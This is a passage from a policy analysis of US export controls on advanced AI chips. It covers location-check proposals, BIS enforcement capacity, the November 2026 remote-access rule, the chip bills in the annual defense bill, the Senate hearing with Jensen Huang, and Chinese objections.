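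"Untested" is a fairer criticism, because nobody has run the test on millions of chips while smugglers tried to defeat it. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack the features that Nvidia's have. Critics of a short deadline say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips need only new software, which IAPS thought could take as little as six months. Before deciding what to require everywhere, the government could run a trial on Blackwell chips in Malaysia and Singapore to see how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail the test.

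### Privacy, security and foreign trust

Data center owners may not want a foreign government to know where their chips are or what the chips are doing. The signal-delay test reveals only an approximate location and nothing about the data on the chip. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to prove their claims about where chips are, not for officials to monitor them at will. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how busy the chips are, from which a competitor could learn something about the owner's business. Nvidia has published the program's code so customers can see what it collects, and says the program can't change anything on their machines.

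The security objection is that any hidden means of controlling a chip could help hackers. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch turns a chip off remotely, and a backdoor is a secret way into it. The signal-delay test needs neither. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches.

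But the fear that location checks could lead to stronger controls is reasonable. IAPS itself discusses chips that would stop working, or work more slowly, if their location couldn't be verified. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. That would be close to the kill switch Nvidia objects to, and a fault in it could shut down an honest customer's data center. Congress could reduce the worry by keeping location checks and these stronger controls in separate bills.

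Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to an American company. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after members of Congress proposed the tracking bill. Critics warn that other governments could buy from Huawei instead, but Huawei's shortage of chips makes that unlikely for now. A Malaysian company that needs an American license may face a long wait, or get no chips at all, if it refuses chips with location checks. Buyers will accept the checks more readily if they get faster approvals in return.

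### How much BIS can check

BIS has few people for this work. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $235 million | $450 million |
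| Staff positions | About 650 (estimate) | 1,077 |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |

The staff estimate comes from the budget request. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 1,077 positions as additions, but the hires it lists, including 290 enforcement agents, add up to only 425. The 1,077 is probably the total including new hires, which would leave about 650 existing positions. That is consistent with the 585 funded positions that GAO, Congress's audit office, counted for 2024. Some positions may be vacant.

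BIS had 12 export control officers, the staff who check on foreign buyers, abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25 in 2026. The United States exports about $2 trillion worth of goods a year, or $80 billion for each of the 25 officers. Most of those goods don't need a license, but the officers have to watch for diversion of everything from aircraft parts to machine tools. An officer visiting two data centers a week would need more than a year to check Malaysia's 117 approved projects alone.

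BIS's record is in dispute. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency was carrying out its mission "more strongly than ever" and that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The law firm Miller Chevalier describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first 18 months, with high staff turnover and slower licensing. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also cited staff losses and slower enforcement. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an agency can impose larger penalties while processing less work.

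### Enforcing old rules or writing new ones

Bureaucracy Times criticizes the November 2026 rule for not establishing how much of the suspected diversion BIS could have dealt with by better enforcing existing controls. The answer depends on how the chips were diverted. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the defendants broke laws that had been in force for years. BIS needed to discover the missing servers earlier, and more officers, random samples and location checks would all have helped. The requested budget increase of $215 million is about 9% of what Company-1 spent on servers.

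New license requirements let BIS review orders in advance, but they give the same employees more applications to read. If BIS adds requirements without adding staff, honest buyers will wait longer and reviewers will have less time to spot a false lease.

Lawful rentals needed a new rule, and location checks won't help BIS enforce it. BIS will need to know who the customers are and how much computing power they use. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each large customer's total computing use twice a year, backed by billing records.

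They would also let accredited private auditors do much of the checking, so it wouldn't depend on government hiring. That could work, but Super Micro's Taiwan manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so BIS should choose the auditors even if exporters pay them.

Money spent on inspections and location checks would probably do more to curb smuggling than another list of restricted countries. BIS can send more inspectors under existing law, but a chip registry or a compulsory location test would need new rules because it would place new obligations on chipmakers and their customers.

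## How policymakers have weighed the arguments

US policymakers responded to smuggling and rentals mainly with new rules. BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, and by December 9 Congress was close to passing three more export control bills as part of the annual defense bill. Each measure has drawbacks, and some don't address smuggling or rentals.

### The Gain AI Act

In 2025, the Senate passed Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. But a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got it removed from that year's defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

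The bill would have restricted sales to China more when chips were scarcer. If Nvidia could make enough for everyone, it could still sell to China after filling American orders. In a severe shortage, American customers might buy every chip, so giving them priority would work like a ban on sales to China. Big American buyers would benefit, while Nvidia would lose some freedom to choose its customers. But the bill would have done little about smuggling or rentals, because smuggled and rented chips initially go to companies outside China.

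Banks's office said that the administration had put the bill's core principles into its January 2026 policy on H200 sales, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register support this. Sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed to make equally or more advanced chips for American users. A seller can also ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, though sales to China were so small that this limit probably never mattered.

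### Licenses for data centers with Chinese customers

The central clause of the November 2026 rule requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement by avoiding questions. The rule also directs sellers and data centers to check for indirect Chinese ownership, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

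The old headquarters test applied only to the company receiving the chips, but the new clause also covers that company's customers. Alibaba's role as Megaspeed's main customer would therefore now matter even if a Singaporean really did own Megaspeed.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s. Running continuously, 758 H100s could pretrain the 32-billion-parameter student model described earlier in about 110 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows for ordinary business customers and smaller models, but not for training a leading model.

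An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, which might be enough to run finished models or do small experiments. But supplying the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent would take more than 1,300 such sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

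The clause also applies after chips are first sold. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Alibaba. That change of use can require a license, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the rule removes the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content. These provisions close obvious ways around the rule, but BIS may not learn of a new customer unless the operator reports it or an inspector asks.

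Data centers that already serve Chinese customers are harder to control. Earlier in 2026, BIS said legitimate operators could keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026). The November rule gives operators that provide significant compute to Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

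That threatens an operator's future supply of chips, so it works best on companies that plan to grow. An operator that has all the chips it needs could keep serving its Chinese customers until its hardware is out of date. BIS chose this indirect method after years of saying that providing computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows that position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it.

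BIS also left some rentals out of the rule. It exempted commercial recommender systems, a large business that it considers harmless. But the same chips can train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell what a customer is using them for. The rule applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American cloud company's data center in Virginia. The US government could cut off that service more easily than one in Malaysia, but until it did, the Chinese company would get the same computing power.

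### Licenses for five more countries

Another clause requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. BIS had long required licenses for exports to groups of countries that it associates with national security risks, the spread of missile technology or arms embargoes. The new rule restores those requirements and extends them to the five countries. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

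The clause mainly targets smuggling. It lets BIS question an order before the servers ship, even when the buyer is a local company that says it will use them itself. It also helps with rentals, because BIS can ask an operator about its customers before approving the chips.

Smugglers can respond by routing chips through a country that isn't on the list. One of the alleged orders in the Super Micro case was to go through a Japanese company, and Japan is not one of the five. BIS can add more countries, but each addition would burden more honest buyers. It would also bring the system closer to the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which the November rule formally repealed.

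American companies don't need a license to send chips to their own operations in the five countries, though the exporter has to report the shipments. This spares Amazon and Microsoft the delays that a Singaporean competitor faces, and this unequal treatment is the main complaint of Singapore's government. The exception covers only the country requirement, so if Microsoft planned to use chips in Malaysia to provide significant compute to Chinese companies, it would still seem to need a license under the data center clause.

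A Chinese-owned company in California, such as Aivres, probably wouldn't qualify for the exception if BIS looks at its ultimate parent. It could still buy chips inside the United States, since the rule covers exports. BIS would then have to catch the problem when the company shipped the servers abroad.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips made for unapproved designers are controlled AI chips, and a less noticed part of the rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This could stop a Chinese company from having AI chips made abroad under a false description. It applies to the production of new chips, so it does not affect Nvidia chips that smugglers have already bought.

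### How the rule was written

BIS said in its press release that two other parts of the government had ordered the rule and written it: the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, and the Treasury Department. The statement is striking because writing export controls is BIS's own job. It suggests that the decision came from outside the Commerce Department, but the press release gives no reason for this. The rule evidently has powerful backing, but BIS still has to enforce it and may be less committed to a rule that others wrote.

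BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication without the usual prior public comment period. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, as saying that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies and other times of need.

Acting quickly gives buyers less time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory before the December 2024 controls. But it also requires operators to follow a new and complicated definition of linked data centers before BIS has heard what is wrong with it. The government was also partly responsible for the emergency. It had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had known for years that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

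### The three bills in the defense bill

A House leader released the text of the annual defense bill, which included three export control measures, on December 8, 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 9, though The Business Times described it as on track to pass within days. The president would then have to sign it.

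Supporters chose the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers submarines, water projects and forest management. A member who dislikes one of the chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. This makes the chip measures likely to pass, but it also lets Congress adopt them with little separate debate.

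Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act in April 2026 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the president signed it at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

The administration already forbids these sales, so the ban wouldn't reduce China's legal supply at first, but it would stop the president from allowing the sales as part of a trade deal. That could matter a great deal, because IFP estimated that selling China even a reduced Blackwell chip could remove most of the American advantage in newly added computing power. The ban would also cover the years in which restrictions seem to matter most, based on Rhodium Group's figures. The drawback is that American negotiators would have less to offer Beijing.

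For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to approve each export separately and certify several things to Congress, including that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply or divert factory capacity. The Gain AI Act rests on the same principle. If officials read this requirement loosely, it would add little more than paperwork. A strict reading would stop nearly all sales during a shortage, because almost any AI chip uses memory or factory capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American customer.

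Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for these chips. It has a similar period to review large arms sales, but it can block one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As of 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale that way. If the new power works similarly, it would mainly delay and publicize chip sales, which could still discourage an administration from approving unpopular ones.

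The bill's remote access provision, which Senator Dave McCormick backs, deals with rentals. It would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite. BIS's November rule already does something close to this, but a later administration could withdraw it. A law would be harder to reverse, and if it covered the rental itself, BIS wouldn't have to rely on threatening an operator's future chip supply.

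The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It is the only one of the three bills aimed mainly at smuggling.

Much would depend on whether the department chose tracking or monitoring. If an exporter could satisfy the requirement with a list of serial numbers, dummy servers with real labels might pass. A technical location check would be harder to fake but would burden manufacturers and customers more. Leaving the choice to the department would let it start with whatever works for each type of chip, but would also give companies a reason to lobby for the weaker option.

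The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. If the president signs the bill at the end of December, that period will end around May 30, 2027.

McGuire said the act would ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can still sell to China. Foreign machines often contain American parts, so the ban could affect sales by companies that have no factory in the United States. Representative Michael Baumgartner described the act less exactly, saying it would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" from China. Existing restrictions already keep the most advanced lithography machines out.

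Negotiators softened the bill before adding it to the defense package. The earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one requires them to get American permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so servicing can matter as much as new sales. Requiring permission gives Washington more control over how tightly it restricts Chinese factories and spares allies an immediate ban. But it allows exceptions, each of which would help China make more chips.

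The MATCH Act may matter more in the long run than the bills on Nvidia, because in Rhodium's scenarios the compute gap in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself. The act would cost allied companies heavily, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If the Dutch and Japanese governments felt that Washington had coerced them, they might be less willing to cooperate on other controls.

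### The Senate hearing

The Senate Banking Committee called Jensen Huang as its only witness on December 3, 2026, for a hearing titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Its chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" of chips going to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said "that door must be slammed shut" and asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript Hendrix published.

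Scott's evidence supports tighter control of both smuggling and rentals, but he treated them as nearly the same problem. Most known rentals were generally legal at the time, so checking more closely whether Nvidia followed the rules would not have stopped them. Scott also gave no estimate in his opening statement of how many chips were involved, though the size of the problem matters in deciding how much trade to give up to solve it.

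Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, was harsher, accusing Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China and blaming the government for letting him put profits ahead of security. Huang's 2025 denial was inaccurate, but the public evidence doesn't establish that he knew this at the time.

Senators also asked Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. He denied sharing sensitive information. A personal relationship with an executive of a major customer is a serious conflict of interest and a good reason to investigate how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. By itself, though, it isn't evidence that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, and it has no bearing on whether a new export control would work.

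Banks said after the hearing that it had "made the case" for passing the legislation immediately, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Huang's admission that smugglers had taken servers with Nvidia chips to China supports the Chip Security Act. It supports the AI Overwatch Act's Blackwell ban less strongly, because smugglers are already breaking a ban. It has almost no bearing on the MATCH Act, which concerns the machines that Chinese factories use.

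The hearing also came too late to have won over Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Faisal reports that Scott agreed to add them to the defense bill shortly before he opened the hearing. The bills had been in preparation for months, and Banks's office had said in July that the AI Overwatch Act was in the Senate's version of the defense bill. Opponents had managed to get the Gain AI Act removed, and the scandal probably made it harder for them to do the same with these measures.

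Nvidia seems to have become less hostile to tighter controls. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang of the lobbying against the Gain AI Act and added, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose from a ban on Blackwell sales than a year earlier.

### What the public thinks

The Ronald Reagan Institute published its annual defense survey on the day of the hearing. IANS reports the results of two questions about chips.

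| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should US semiconductor trade policy put first? | Preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI: 64% | Letting American companies sell their technology abroad: 24% |
| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | Support: 57% | Oppose: 36% |

Banks said over 60% of Americans believed the country shouldn't send its best chips to China. He seems to have combined the two poll questions, since the one about limiting sales had 57% support. That is still a clear majority, but more than a third of those polled were opposed, so the public was less united than the senators at the hearing.

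Respondents to the first question also had to choose between two aims that don't always conflict. Someone who wanted to sell chips to Qatar but not to China would have had trouble answering, because "abroad" includes both. Neither question mentioned smuggling, rentals or the costs of new controls. The survey is good evidence that most Americans accept limits on direct sales to China, but poor evidence of their views on licenses for Malaysia or compulsory location checks.

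### Which measures address which problem

The table separates the parts of each measure, because a single bill can contain provisions with quite different purposes.

| Measure | Smuggling | Remote access | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain AI Act | No | No | Dropped in 2025; some principles in the H200 policy |
| November rule: data center licenses | No | Yes | In force since November 19 |
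| November rule: licenses for five countries | Yes | Partly | In force since November 19 |
| AI Overwatch Act: Blackwell ban | No | No | In the defense bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act: remote access provision | No | Yes | In the defense bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Yes | No | In the defense bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | No | No | In the defense bill, not yet law |

The Blackwell ban and the MATCH Act rest on the broader argument that the United States should limit China's computing power, and they address neither smuggling nor distillation. None of the measures in the table stops a Chinese company from collecting an American model's answers, a practice Congress has addressed in a separate bill.

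The measures affect one another because a ban on direct sales makes smuggling more profitable, and a limit on rentals could send some customers to smugglers. The Blackwell ban and the remote access controls are therefore more likely to work if inspections and location checks improve at the same time. The Chip Security Act would help by requiring chip tracking, but that requirement achieves little if BIS lacks the staff to investigate missing chips.

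### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Some opponents object to attaching the chip provisions to the defense bill, as well as to the provisions themselves. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to pass the bill without them to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Voting on the provisions separately would give Congress more time to examine each one. This would be most useful for the Chip Security Act, because location checks have had little large-scale testing. But the delay would also do harm if smuggling continued in the meantime.

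The warning about harm applies to some measures more than others. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales to China costs Nvidia little of the revenue it expected to earn. The MATCH Act would take away business that toolmakers have now, and license requirements for five countries can delay sales to honest customers. An opponent could therefore reasonably accept the ban and reject the other measures, although supporters have bundled them all together.

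The Chinese government opposes all of these controls. On November 17, its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

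The second phrase refers to a country applying its laws outside its borders. The rule does apply abroad, since it can require a Malaysian company to get an American license to change what it does with chips in its own building. The United States justifies this on the grounds that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept the conditions when they buy them. That argument is more convincing for new sales than for chips bought before the rule existed. Beijing also has a practical reason to object, because Chinese companies would lose computing power that they were renting lawfully.

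Both ministries said that the rule went against understandings between the two countries. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that they made their statements days before a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. The timing gave Beijing a reason to sound severe and Washington something to bargain with, since an administration can soften its own rule.

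The three bills would leave less room for such bargaining. In July, Beijing had already denounced the plan to put them into the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills appeal to supporters mainly because the president couldn't trade the restrictions away. But that would also make it harder to ease them if China offered something valuable in return, such as limits on its own most dangerous AI models.
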